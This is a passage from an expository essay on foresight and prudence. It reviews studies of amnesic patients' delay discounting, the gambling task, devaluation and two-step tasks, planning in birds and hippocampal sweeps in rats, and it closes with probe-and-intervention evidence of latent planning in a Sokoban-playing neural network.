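All twelve patience scores are within one standard deviation of the healthy average. The six people's mean scores are −0.11 for $100 and 0.04 for $2,000, so there is no sign that they shared a tendency to neglect the future. A sample of six is too small to rule out a modest effect, but someone confined to the present should take almost any immediate offer, and none of the six came close to that.

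Kwan also asked them informally how they had decided. D.A. said he had estimated inflation and interest rates, which drew on his former profession. K.C., B.L. and S.N. relied on a "gut feeling", and D.G. said he had wondered whether he could wait that long. K.C. could not imagine ways to spend the money and kept saying he supposed he would put it in the bank. Nobody reported spontaneously picturing an occasion for spending it.

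These results are strong evidence against one version of James's requirement. People can give a later good its usual weight without recalling past episodes of their lives or picturing future ones. But the patients had lost much less than James's frog. They still knew what money is and that a year is longer than a week. K.C. was also an adult when he had his accident, so any saving or spending habits he had already formed may have survived.

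The task also did not require participants to predict that waiting would bring $2,000, because they could read it on the screen. Like Facchin's Benedetta following signs to the cathedral, they had information about an absent outcome in front of them. Even a present-input agent with a suitable policy could make the same choices. James's walker under the maple has no such help, since nobody tells him that an hour's rest now would bring rheumatism on Thursday. The task measures how much weight people give to a future outcome once someone has described it, but prudence usually also requires thinking of the outcome in the first place.

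Losing one's past is also different from losing the ability to construct imaginary scenes. *Episodic future thinking and future-based decision-making in a case of retrograde amnesia* (2018) describes a man who, after a cardiac arrest, could not remember any event from his past, although his general knowledge and his ability to form new memories were fairly well preserved. He could not imagine events in his own future, which the lost memories might have helped him do, but he could imagine fictitious events that did not involve him.

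### Does imagining the future help?

Healthy people usually become more patient if they first imagine something they will be doing when the later reward arrives. Kwan expected amnesia to remove this effect. At least a month after the first test, the same participants listed a plausible personal event for each delay, such as a granddaughter's birthday party in a month. They could use calendars, and S.N.'s mother supplied several of his more distant events. Participants then imagined each event before making the choices for that delay, and a reminder of it stayed on the screen.

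As the last column of the table shows, imagining these events affected D.G. and B.L. more than the average healthy person. K.C. showed the weakest effect, at about the fifth percentile. How much difficulty a person had imagining the future did not predict the size of the effect. Kwan's explanation is that knowing in outline that there will be a party may be enough, even for someone who can't picture the guests. In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues frame this question as whether detailed imagining of the future is necessary.

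Another possible explanation, which Kwan also considers, is that the two people who responded best, D.G. and B.L., may have had some working hippocampal tissue left. Both had been deprived of oxygen, which can leave parts of the hippocampus intact. B.L.'s damage was confined to one part of it, and the extent of D.G.'s is unknown because he could not have a brain scan. K.C. and D.A. had the most widespread damage to both temporal lobes. Individuals also vary widely, and imagining the future made a few of the healthy participants less patient.

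Daniela Palombo and colleagues got a different result in 2015. Their amnesic participants discounted normally without cues, as Kwan's did, but imagining future events did not make them more patient. Kwan points out that Palombo's team gave people standard scenes and asked them to picture spending a particular sum, such as $42 at a theatre in two months. Kwan's participants chose events from their own lives and did not have to imagine doing anything specific, so they could rely more on general knowledge about themselves.

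Another of Kwan's experiments makes this difference more plausible. People with mild or moderate amnesia described future events in more detail when she gave them specific, personal prompts instead of single words such as "lemon". Many studies use single words, so they have probably overestimated how much of this ability their patients have lost. K.C. did not take part, and his amnesia was so severe that the finding may not apply to him.

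### Waiting through the delay

Experiments on rats seem to contradict the human results. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* cites several studies in which hippocampal damage made rats discount delayed rewards more steeply. But rats can't be told how long they will have to wait for a larger reward. They have to learn the delays by experiencing them, so hippocampal damage might affect their learning or their sense of time instead of their concern for the future.

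To test whether experiencing delays makes a difference, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023), in *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced*, had people with hippocampal damage wait through real delays and receive real rewards. The damage affected their choices, so the hippocampus seems to matter more when people experience delays than when they read about them. But these patients persistently chose the delayed option, which doesn't suggest that people without a hippocampus live only for the present. It isn't good evidence of greater prudence either, because repeatedly choosing the later reward could also be a failure to adjust to the burden of waiting.

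Recent research on illness has revived the idea that poor imagination makes people impatient. *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* (Dubois, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers studies of Alzheimer's disease, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. According to an accompanying editorial, *Exploring future thinking processes in intertemporal choice and delay discounting*, difficulty imagining the future goes together with altered discounting in all three conditions. It links both problems to disruption of the hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

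These illnesses are less informative than a lesion that mainly affects memory, because they can change mood, motivation and several brain networks at once. A depressed person might imagine the future vaguely and also not expect to enjoy a reward next year, without the vague imagining causing the low expectation. K.C.'s case is more informative for James's question, because he could not imagine his future at all but still discounted delayed rewards normally.

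*Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* (2025) describes recordings from people choosing between immediate and delayed rewards. How strongly neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala responded to features of the choice may be related to how patient a person is. This activity does not show that the hippocampus is necessary for such choices, because a brain region can contribute to a decision in healthy people even if other regions could take over without it.

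### Planning after hippocampal damage

A person can choose between two sums on a screen without working out what leads to what. Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody tested the ability to work out such links in 2017 with the two-step task. In this task, each first choice usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other. An animal that plans will therefore respond differently to a reward depending on whether it reached it by the usual or the unusual route.

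After long training, the rats mostly behaved like planners. The experimenters then used the drug muscimol to temporarily silence parts of the rats' brains. According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, silencing either the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the bottom of the frontal lobes, made the rats rely less on planning. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports that silencing the hippocampus selectively impaired planning.

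Because the drug's effect was temporary, the rats probably still knew where each choice led, but they seem to have been less able to use that knowledge while the hippocampus was inactive. Temporary inactivation gives better evidence about planning than a permanent lesion would, because the experimenters could compare the same rat with and without the drug before the rest of its brain had time to adapt.

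However, a rat on this task uses what it knows both to choose a place and to learn from each reward which place is currently better. Later work by the same group, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, concludes that the orbitofrontal cortex's role is in learning. A rat that loses this region could therefore plan less well because it misjudges what the places are worth, even if it can still predict where each choice will lead. The same caution applies to the effect of silencing the hippocampus.

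In 2019, Oliver Vikbladh and colleagues studied patients whose epilepsy surgery had removed the front of one temporal lobe, including hippocampal tissue. The patients planned less on the two-step task than healthy people did. Both groups also had to remember the location of an object in a virtual space. According to *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, healthy people who planned more also relied more on the boundaries of the space to remember locations, and differences in intelligence did not explain this. The relationship was much weaker in the patients, as one would expect if both abilities normally depend on the same hippocampal map.

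These findings are compatible with Kwan's. Her participants could read the outcome of each choice on the screen, whereas people doing the two-step task must infer it from what they know about the routes. Hippocampal damage could therefore impair the use of a world model without changing how much weight people give to a known future reward. Vikbladh's patients also kept one hippocampus, so we can't infer from their results how well someone could plan with neither.

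The connection may also matter outside the laboratory. The 2025 study of drinking intentions found that people with alcohol use disorder were better at carrying out a plan to drink less if their hippocampal activity showed stronger signs of model-based learning. Carrying out such a plan takes a kind of prudence that is harder to exercise than choosing a larger sum on a form. The finding is a correlation, though, so it doesn't show that better planning caused the restraint.

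### The gambling task

Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues used a card game in 1994 to study people who had good memories but made disastrous decisions after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In what is now called the Iowa gambling task, the player draws cards from four decks without knowing what they contain. Two decks pay $100 a card and the other two pay $50, but all of them also impose occasional losses. For every ten cards, the results are:

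High-paying decks: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250

Low-paying decks: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

Healthy players gradually moved to the low-paying decks, but the patients kept drawing from the high-paying ones and lost money. Bechara and colleagues described the patients as insensitive to future consequences. In a later study, they found that healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, apparently before they could explain why it was bad. The patients did not develop this reaction. Some could say which decks were bad but still chose them.

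Damasio proposed that bodily reactions guide choice by marking options as good or bad, somewhat as a cached value would. On this account, the patients could have remembered their losses accurately but lacked the signal that makes those losses influence their choices. If so, representing a bad consequence may not be enough for prudence.

In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the evidence about healthy players. They questioned people repeatedly and in much more detail about each deck. Players who were choosing well could nearly always report enough about the decks to explain their choices. The earlier questions had probably been too vague to detect this knowledge. The game therefore no longer provides good evidence that people choose prudently before they know why, though Maia and McClelland did not rule out that the bodily reactions have an effect.

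Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah objected instead to the order of the cards. In the original game, the high-paying decks start with a run of wins, so players first learn to like them and later have to change their minds. In 2005, Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the large losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. The patients could evidently avoid a deck that would lose them money in the long run. Their trouble with the original game was probably that they could not easily reverse a preference they had already formed.

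This makes the patients resemble the cached-value learner who keeps walking past the maple after the illness has become harmless. The comparison is imperfect, because the patients did not adjust even as they kept losing, whereas the walker changes his mind once he has tried resting often enough. The damage may have slowed the process that revises values while leaving the old values in place.

People with hippocampal damage also do badly at this game, but apparently for another reason. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of human lesion studies, hippocampal patients developed no preference for any deck, whereas people with ventromedial damage tended to prefer the risky ones. Removing the pause between draws reduced the demand on memory but did not help the hippocampal patients. They sweated before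 drawing and after wins or losses, so they seem to have reacted to individual results without learning how the decks differed.

Someone who cannot learn what the decks in the Iowa task contain may still handle risk sensibly when the odds are known. Kwan gave her six amnesic participants choices such as $1,000 for certain or a 75% chance of $2,000, and all of them responded to the odds about as healthy people did. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues studied K.C.'s gambling in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour in a person with episodic amnesia* and similarly concluded that amnesic people's failure on the Iowa task probably does not come from ignoring future consequences. Players need a running record of what each deck has paid, and an experimenter can supply that information by writing the odds on the screen.

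*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) used the board game Four-in-a-Row to test planning in 30 people with ventromedial damage, 19 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 20 healthy people. The whole position was visible and the rules did not change, so players could predict the consequences of a move without building up a record of earlier outcomes. The patients with ventromedial damage still played worse, because they overlooked relevant features of the board and searched fewer moves ahead.

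The same people also took the two-step task, and the three groups did equally well. But neither the patients nor the healthy participants showed any sign of planning, so the task could not have detected a loss of planning in the patients.

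## Behavioural tests of foresight in animals and people

An intact animal has all its kinds of memory working at once, so we can't tell just by watching it choose which one it is using. Experimenters therefore use tests such as outcome devaluation, which can distinguish a planner from a learner that relies on cached values.

### A food the rat no longer wants

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats earned one by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of what they did. The experimenters then used illness to make one group averse to the earned food and a control group averse to the free food. They then gave both groups access to the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

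The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less. General sickness or fear of the chamber can't explain this, because the control rats had also been ill and had eaten the same two foods there. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now had an unpleasant result, because the lever produced nothing. A cached value for pressing would not have changed, so the rats must have stored information about which food the lever produced.

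Earlier experiments were harder to interpret. In 1930, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik let rats spend ten days exploring a maze with no food in it. The day after these rats first found food at the end, they made far fewer wrong turns, which suggests that they had learned the layout without any reward. Blaisdell (2008), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, notes that the animal in such studies encounters something new at the goal, which might directly train a new response. Adams and Dickinson avoided this problem by changing the food's value while the animals were away from the lever.

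Blaisdell considers a 1985 experiment by Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla even more compelling. Each rat learned two actions, such as pressing a lever for sugar solution and pulling a chain for pellets. After the experimenters paired one food with a mild toxin, the rats did less of the action that had produced that food but kept doing the other. The rats must have connected each action with its own outcome.

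But Blaisdell adds that rats usually must encounter the devalued food again after the treatment before they will work less for it. Adams initially failed to find the effect because he left this step out. This fits Papineau's account of Dickinson's thirsty rats quite well. A rat that tastes the food again may simply stop wanting it, and then nothing triggers its disposition to press when it wants that food. The rat would need to store a link between the lever and a particular food, but it wouldn't need to predict at the lever what pressing would bring.

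### Does practice turn planning into habit?

Adams reported in 1982 that the effect depends on the amount of training. After rats developed an aversion to the pellets, those that had earned 100 in training pressed less, but those that had earned 500 kept pressing. Psychologists took this to show that behaviour gradually shifts from planning to habit with repetition.

The finding that extensive training makes rats insensitive to changes in an outcome's value is less general than textbooks tend to suggest. *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Colwill and Rescorla, 1985) reported the opposite. One possible reason is that rats with a choice between two actions seem to stay sensitive to outcomes for longer than rats with only one action available.

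A rat that has formed a habit does not necessarily lose its knowledge of the outcome. In 2003, Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in heavily trained rats, and the rats went back to pressing less for a devalued food. They had evidently kept this knowledge but stopped acting on it.

The evidence in people is weaker. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, let them eat one snack until they were tired of it, and then tested them without rewards. People trained for three days cut back less on pressing for that snack than people trained for one day. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to get a similar effect, the last two of which closely copied Tricomi's procedure.

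In the last column of the table, a number above 1 shows how many times better the results fit the hypothesis that extra training makes no difference to devaluation than the hypothesis that it makes a difference.

| What people did | People | Shorter and longer training | Support for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Pressed pedals to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
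| Pressed keys for pictures of coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| Pressed keys for M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | 1 or 3 days (about 1,900 or 8,600 presses) | 3.96 |
| Pressed keys for M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 1 or 3 days (about 2,100 or 11,400 presses) | 3.71 |

In the shock experiment, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participant so. Participants then cut their responses to the harmless signal by 74% on average and their responses to the other signal by only 2%. Only the noise experiment's results weakly suggest an effect of training, and even there the group with the most training was no less flexible than the group with the least.

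These five experiments failed to strengthen habits, but they don't show that people have none. Participants in all of them still responded somewhat for outcomes they no longer wanted, especially in the two snack experiments. Healthy people may also form habits but easily override them in a quiet laboratory. de Wit and colleagues point out that Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which might have made overriding harder. De Wit's participants also heard every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more food, whereas Tricomi's heard this only on the first day. A few days may also be too short to form a habit, since one diary study found that it took 66 days on average.

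Newer procedures have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moved the task into a game on participants' phones and found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. However, the most engaged players, who had the most practice and rewards, were more likely to stay flexible, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after a single session of about an hour. The experimenters had to exclude about half the participants from one experiment and 30% from the next, and they have not yet compared their measure with people's everyday habits.

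Someone could also pass a devaluation test using only a successor representation, which stores predictions of where a choice will end up but not the steps in between. These predictions become wrong when the route to an outcome changes. Momennejad (2017) tested people with changes to rewards and changes to sequences of events, and found that they adjusted more readily to the new rewards. People who always planned with a complete model should have adjusted equally well to both. Some human foresight therefore seems to use stored predictions of this kind.

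### The two-step task

A devaluation test surprises each participant only once. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed the two-step task to test a similar question repeatedly. Seventeen people each did 201 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to one second screen 70% of the time and to a different one the other 30%, and the other symbol had the reverse odds. On the second screen they chose between two more symbols, each with some chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

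Suppose the left symbol usually leads to the pink screen and the right one to the blue screen. A player chooses left, lands on blue by an unusual transition, and wins. A learner with cached values credits the choice that came before the win and becomes more likely to choose left again. A planner thinks better of the blue screen and works out how to get back there. If the win raises the planner's estimate of the blue screen by 0.1, the two first choices gain:

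Left: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

Right: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

So the planner becomes less likely to repeat the choice that won. The full pattern is:

| Last trial | Learner with cached values | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route, win | Tends to repeat the first choice | Tends to repeat it |
| Usual route, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Unusual route, win | Tends to repeat it | Tends to switch |
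| Unusual route, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat it |

Daw and colleagues found a mixture of reliance on cached values and planning. Winning made people more likely to repeat a choice, but the route by which they had won also mattered. In a fitted model that combined both strategies, the median weights were 61% for cached values and 39% for planning. Individuals varied a lot, and ten of the 17 participants were sensitive to the route in the way a planner would be.

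Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) dispute this interpretation in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recall that they had set out to study habits but got results that neither strategy could explain. They suspected that participants had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract symbols and percentages with a story that gave a cause for each event. On average, people then behaved much more like pure planners. Simulations showed that someone who plans with a mistaken model of the task can appear to rely partly on cached values, which could explain the earlier mixture.

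Another group later gave the same instructions to 59 people. The better instructions strengthened planning, but a win still made people somewhat more likely to repeat a choice, whichever route had led to the win, even after the researchers excluded everyone who had misunderstood. This effect grew when each option stayed in the same place on the screen, so that the same symbol always went with the same hand movement. Part of the original mixture therefore seems to have come from confusion and part from real habits of response.

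An agent that doesn't plan can also be mistaken for one that does. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that after fairly small changes to the design, an agent that has only cached values can produce the planner's pattern. A learner could also notice which screen has recently led to reward and keep a separate cached value for each case, much as the wayfarer kept separate values for resting with and without medicine. This is a particular worry with animals, which often do thousands of trials and have time to learn such shortcuts.

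People may also have a model that they don't use. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* followed people's hand movements and found that they often knew which screen was coming, even though their first choices did not reflect it. They may have had little reason to use this knowledge. In simulations reported in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, planning earned no more money than cached values in the original task. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) argue in *When models matter* that people plan more or less depending on what the situation demands.

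Some newer versions of the task avoid these difficulties. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* uses two starting points with equivalent options, and each option always leads to the same place. A planner who finds a good destination from one start should immediately head for it from the other, while a learner who stores a separate value for each option has to discover it again. The predictable outcomes also encourage people to plan.

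The theorem about agents with many goals does not establish whether an agent uses the model it encodes. The two-step task shows that people, too, can have a model without using it, so a low planning score is poor evidence that someone does not represent consequences.

### Jays that store tomorrow's breakfast

The rats and people in these tasks wanted food or money at the moment they chose. Prudence often requires providing for a need one doesn't have yet, and some psychologists have thought that only humans do this. This idea is usually called the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, after Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler. The young squirrel shows that an inherited routine can provide for a future need, so a useful test must involve a future problem for which the animal has no ready-made solution.

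Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues published a test of foresight in 2007. They kept western scrub-jays, which hide food in the wild, in cages with a compartment at each end. For six days, each jay spent the morning in one compartment or the other, and it always got breakfast in one and never in the other. In the evenings it had powdered pine nuts, which it could eat but not hide. One evening, the experimenters gave it whole pine nuts and put a tray for hiding food in each compartment. The jays hid about three times as many nuts in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast as in the other.

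The jays had never been able to hide food there before, so they couldn't have learned that hiding it in that compartment was useful. In a further experiment, the jays always got peanuts for breakfast in one compartment and dog kibble in the other. When they received both foods in the evening, they tended to hide peanuts in the kibble compartment and kibble in the peanut compartment. A jay that just hid more food wherever it had felt hungry would not do this, since it had eaten breakfast in both places.

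Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected in 2008 that simpler tendencies could explain each experiment's result. A jay might hide food in places it associates with hunger, and it might also prefer to spread each kind of food around. Neither tendency requires the bird to think about the next morning. Needing a different tendency for each result makes the explanation a little untidy, but food-storing birds could plausibly have both.

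Later evidence has made the jay results look less secure. In 2021, Piero Amodio, Clayton and colleagues ran two experiments with Eurasian jays in which planning predicted a different distribution of food from a learned rule of hiding more of a food wherever it had been scarce. The jays matched neither prediction and spread their food about evenly. This was a different species and a more complicated procedure, so the result doesn't refute the original finding, but nobody has yet shown that jays plan rather than follow such a rule.

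### Ravens, stones and tokens

Jays specialise in storing food, so it is hard to rule out that they follow some inherited rule when they do it. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath therefore tested ravens on tasks with no obvious equivalent in the wild. They taught five ravens to open a box by dropping a stone into it, and to give a person a token in exchange for food. Later, when the box or the person was gone, they offered each raven a tray with the useful object among several useless ones. The raven could use the object only when the box or the person came back.

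The ravens picked the right object in roughly four out of five trials with a 15-minute delay and nearly nine out of ten with a 17-hour delay. When the experimenters added a small piece of food that the raven could eat at once, the ravens still chose the stone or token about three-quarters of the time and got better food later. One raven worked out another way to open the box, so the experimenters dropped her from the stone trials.

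Kabadayi and Osvath concluded in 2017 that ravens plan as flexibly as great apes. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf replied in the same year that the stone and token had repeatedly led to food during training, whereas the other objects on the tray had not. A raven that always took the object that had most often led to food would choose correctly after any delay, whether or not it expected the box to return. Osvath and Kabadayi rejected this explanation, and the debate then turned to what this kind of learning can achieve.

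### What associative learning can reproduce

In 2018, Johan Lind simulated the raven experiments and an earlier study in which apes saved tools for later use. His simulated animals had no model of future events. They learned the value of responding to each object in a certain way, and the sight of an object could itself become rewarding if it regularly came before food, an effect psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. It works much like the temporal-difference learning by which the wayfarer came to avoid damp ground.

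In training, the stone comes just before the good food in the box, so the stone becomes valuable. Suppose the good food is worth 10, the small piece of food 2, and the useless objects nothing. Once the stone's value rises above 2, the simulated raven chooses it over everything else on the tray, including the small piece of food. The bird is just taking the most valuable thing in front of it, even though this looks like self-control. The delay doesn't matter because the stone gained its value during training, when the raven could use it immediately.

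Lind's simulations reproduced the main patterns in both studies, and he concluded that nobody can rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of them. The simulations support that conclusion, but they don't show that ravens learn this way, since a planner with the same experience would also choose the stone. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* reports a similar result for jays, with a learning system that reproduces 28 experiments without representing future events.

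The best reply is an experiment in which all the tools have been useful before. Markus Boeckle and colleagues published one in 2020 with New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild. Each crow saw a baited apparatus, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. Different apparatuses needed different tools, and the objects included a tool that had been useful elsewhere and a small piece of food. The crows chose the tool that suited the apparatus they had just seen.

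A crow that gave each tool a single fixed value couldn't have produced this result, because the best tool changed with the task. But the crow could have learned something like "after seeing the tube, take the stick". Following that rule would require remembering the tube for five minutes, which a present-input agent can't do, but it wouldn't require predicting anything. A stronger test would give the crow an apparatus for which it had never chosen a tool in advance, and count only its first choice. Repeated trials are a problem throughout this research because each one gives the animal another chance to learn a rule that makes prediction unnecessary.

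### A picture of the present

Christoph Hoerl and Teresa McCormack proposed in 2019 that animals might do all this without thinking about other times. On their theory, animals and human infants have only a *temporal updating system*. This maintains a picture of how the world is now, including parts the animal can't currently see, and changes it as new information comes in. It keeps no record that things used to be different. Older children and adults also have a *temporal reasoning system*, which represents events as happening at particular times.

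The updating system could produce behaviour that looks like memory of a past event. In 1998, Clayton and Dickinson found that scrub-jays looked for hidden worms, their favourite food, after four hours but preferred hidden nuts after 124 hours, by which time the worms would have rotted. Hoerl and McCormack can explain this without supposing that the jays represent hiding the worms as a past event. They can say that the jay's picture of its surroundings contains "worms here", and that some internal timer removes the entry after a few days.

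Their theory makes at least one distinctive prediction. Suppose an experimenter fills a jar with honey and then empties it, but an animal learns about the emptying first and the filling afterwards. If the animal just updates its picture of the world with each new piece of information, it will expect honey. To realise that the jar is empty, it has to represent the order of the events separately from the order in which it learned about them. McCormack and Hoerl had found that four-year-old children have trouble with such problems.

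The strongest objection is that planning needs more than one representation. A raven that chooses a stone because it will open the box has to represent the box as open while it is shut or absent. If that simply updated the raven's representation of the present, the raven would believe that the box was open. So the animal needs some way to represent a state without taking it to be actual, which requires more than updating.

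Hoerl and McCormack could answer that the raven represents the open box as something it can bring about, but not as something that will happen at a certain time. This seems coherent, since a cook can learn from a recipe that beating egg whites makes them stiff without thinking of any particular time. But the reply concedes a lot, because James's argument required only that the creature represent what would follow from acting. If animals can do that, they can deliberate in his sense even if they can't think about particular future times. Prudence is a harder case, since giving a later good its due weight seems to require some sensitivity to how much later it is. A discount built into a cached value or an internal timer could provide that sensitivity without any thought about time.

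Researchers have also tested whether animals can prepare for two incompatible futures, an ability that James's weighing of one motive against another seems to require. In 2016, Redshaw and Suddendorf dropped a reward into a tube that forked into two exits. Most four-year-old children held a hand under each exit from the start, but apes and two-year-olds usually covered only one. In 2023, Jan Engelmann and colleagues found stronger evidence of such preparation in chimpanzees, using an easier task. Each chimpanzee had two pieces of food, and a human competitor might steal one of them. The chimpanzees protected both pieces more often when either could be the target than when they could tell which one was. A chimpanzee might do this by reacting to two visible threats at once, so the result does not show that it compared two imagined thefts.

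### Activity that runs ahead of the rat

In all these experiments, researchers infer a prediction from a choice. Brain recordings can sometimes show what looks like the prediction itself. Psychologists have known since the 1930s that rats often stop at a junction in a maze and look one way and then the other. Tolman thought they were mentally trying out the alternatives, but he could observe only their behaviour.

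Many neurons in the rat hippocampus are place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. By recording enough of them at once, experimenters can work out the rat's position from the neurons alone. Adam Johnson and David Redish did this in 2007 with rats at the choice points of a maze. While a rat paused, the decoded position moved ahead of it down one arm, then down the other. These sweeps ran ahead of the rat more than behind it, so they were not simply replaying where it had just been. They also changed as the rat gained experience of the task.

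This is close to what Dewey meant by rehearsal. Behaviour alone could not have revealed it, because a rat that turned left might have been following a cached value, a rule or a plan. The recordings show activity connected with each alternative before the turn, without any cue from the far ends of the arms. In 2009, Matthijs van der Meer and Redish found that some neurons in the ventral striatum that respond to reward also became active at choice points, when no reward was present. A rat that represented both the places and their value would have the information needed to compare them.

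However, the recordings don't show whether the sweep influences the rat's choice or only accompanies a decision the rat makes by other means. In 2021, Anna Gillespie, Loren Frank and colleagues looked at a related kind of hippocampal activity, in which neurons rapidly replay a route while the animal is still. In their task, the replayed routes matched places the rat had visited before better than the place it chose next. In the muscimol experiment, silencing the hippocampus did make rats plan less, but silencing disrupts everything the region does. A more direct test would be to change the content of one sweep and see whether the rat turns the other way.

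A finding from 2025 makes the sweeps harder to interpret as deliberation. Abraham Vollan, Edvard Moser and colleagues recorded from freely moving rats and found that the decoded position swept outward, alternately left and right, many times a second, whether or not the rat had a decision to make. The pattern continued even during sleep. The sweeps Johnson and Redish saw at the junction could therefore be a general way of scanning the surroundings, which a rat may or may not use when it chooses.

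The same recordings bear on James's claim that representations come only from the animal's own past. Some of the sweeps reached into places where the rat had never been and could not go, so they can't be replays of visits. The rat may have seen these places from a distance, though, and its brain seems able to extend a map beyond the paths it has travelled.

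## Inside game-playing networks trained without a planner

Experimenters can't easily rewrite a single sweep in a rat's hippocampus, but they can read and overwrite all of an artificial neural network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Several groups have used this access to look for *latent planning*, which is planning that happens in a network's activations and never appears in its output. They have mostly studied networks that play a game well without a built-in procedure for looking ahead.

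### Reading a prediction and changing it

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Suppose a network steers a robot through a maze. If a probe can predict from the activations at the entrance which exit the robot will use ten moves later, those activations contain information about where the robot will go.

A probe's success at predicting the exit is weak evidence that the network has worked it out, because a powerful enough probe could solve the maze itself. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and compare them with probes that receive only the raw input, or the activations of an untrained network. Even if the information is in the network, it may not affect the output, just as people doing the two-step task can have a model of it without using it.

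Researchers test for influence with an *intervention*. They alter the activations so that the probe would read a different prediction, then let the network keep running. If the robot now heads for the other exit, those activations were helping to guide it. If it crashes into a wall, the change may only have damaged the network. To be convincing, an intervention has to produce the behaviour that the new prediction implies.

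### The Sokoban experiment

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used both methods on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. One careless push can make a level unsolvable even though the player can still make other moves. Following present cues can therefore have the irreversible bad effects that Kirsh warned about.

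The network has a design called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick". Every layer keeps 32 activations for each square of the 8 × 8 board and carries them over to the next move. The network learned from reward over 250 million moves, without a built-in world model or search procedure. Earlier work had found that it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Planning might explain this improvement, but so might a complicated set of heuristics.

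Researchers usually define planning as the use of an explicit world model, which would have settled the question against this network in advance. Bush and colleagues instead set three conditions:

1. The agent forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

They guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of facts about single squares, and they probed for two such facts. One was the direction from which the player would next step onto a square, and the other was the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each could take one of five values (up, down, left, right or never). The correct value depends on what the network does later, so the researchers knew it only after the episode had ended.

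The simplest probes received only the 32 activations for one square, yet they predicted both facts about that square far better than probes that received the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-board probes a lot but hardly helped the probes that received activations, so the network seems to store its prediction about each square at that square. This comparison rules out the possibility that the probes worked out the routes themselves. It is a fairly weak test, though, and weaker evidence than the interventions, because a simple probe that receives a few squares of the raw board has no way to work out a route.

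The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. In half the levels the player had to walk to the boxes, and in the other half it had to push a box to a target. The network normally took the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and added the pattern for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of about the same size.

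| Layer altered | Walking route, learned pattern | Walking route, random pattern | Box route, learned pattern | Box route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, but their success varied greatly between patterns, so a crude disturbance can sometimes divert the network from the short route. The learned patterns did much better, especially in the last layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes also decoded a different plan after the intervention, one that followed the long route. This intervention is more informative than a lesion because the network still solved the puzzle, in the way the researchers had chosen.

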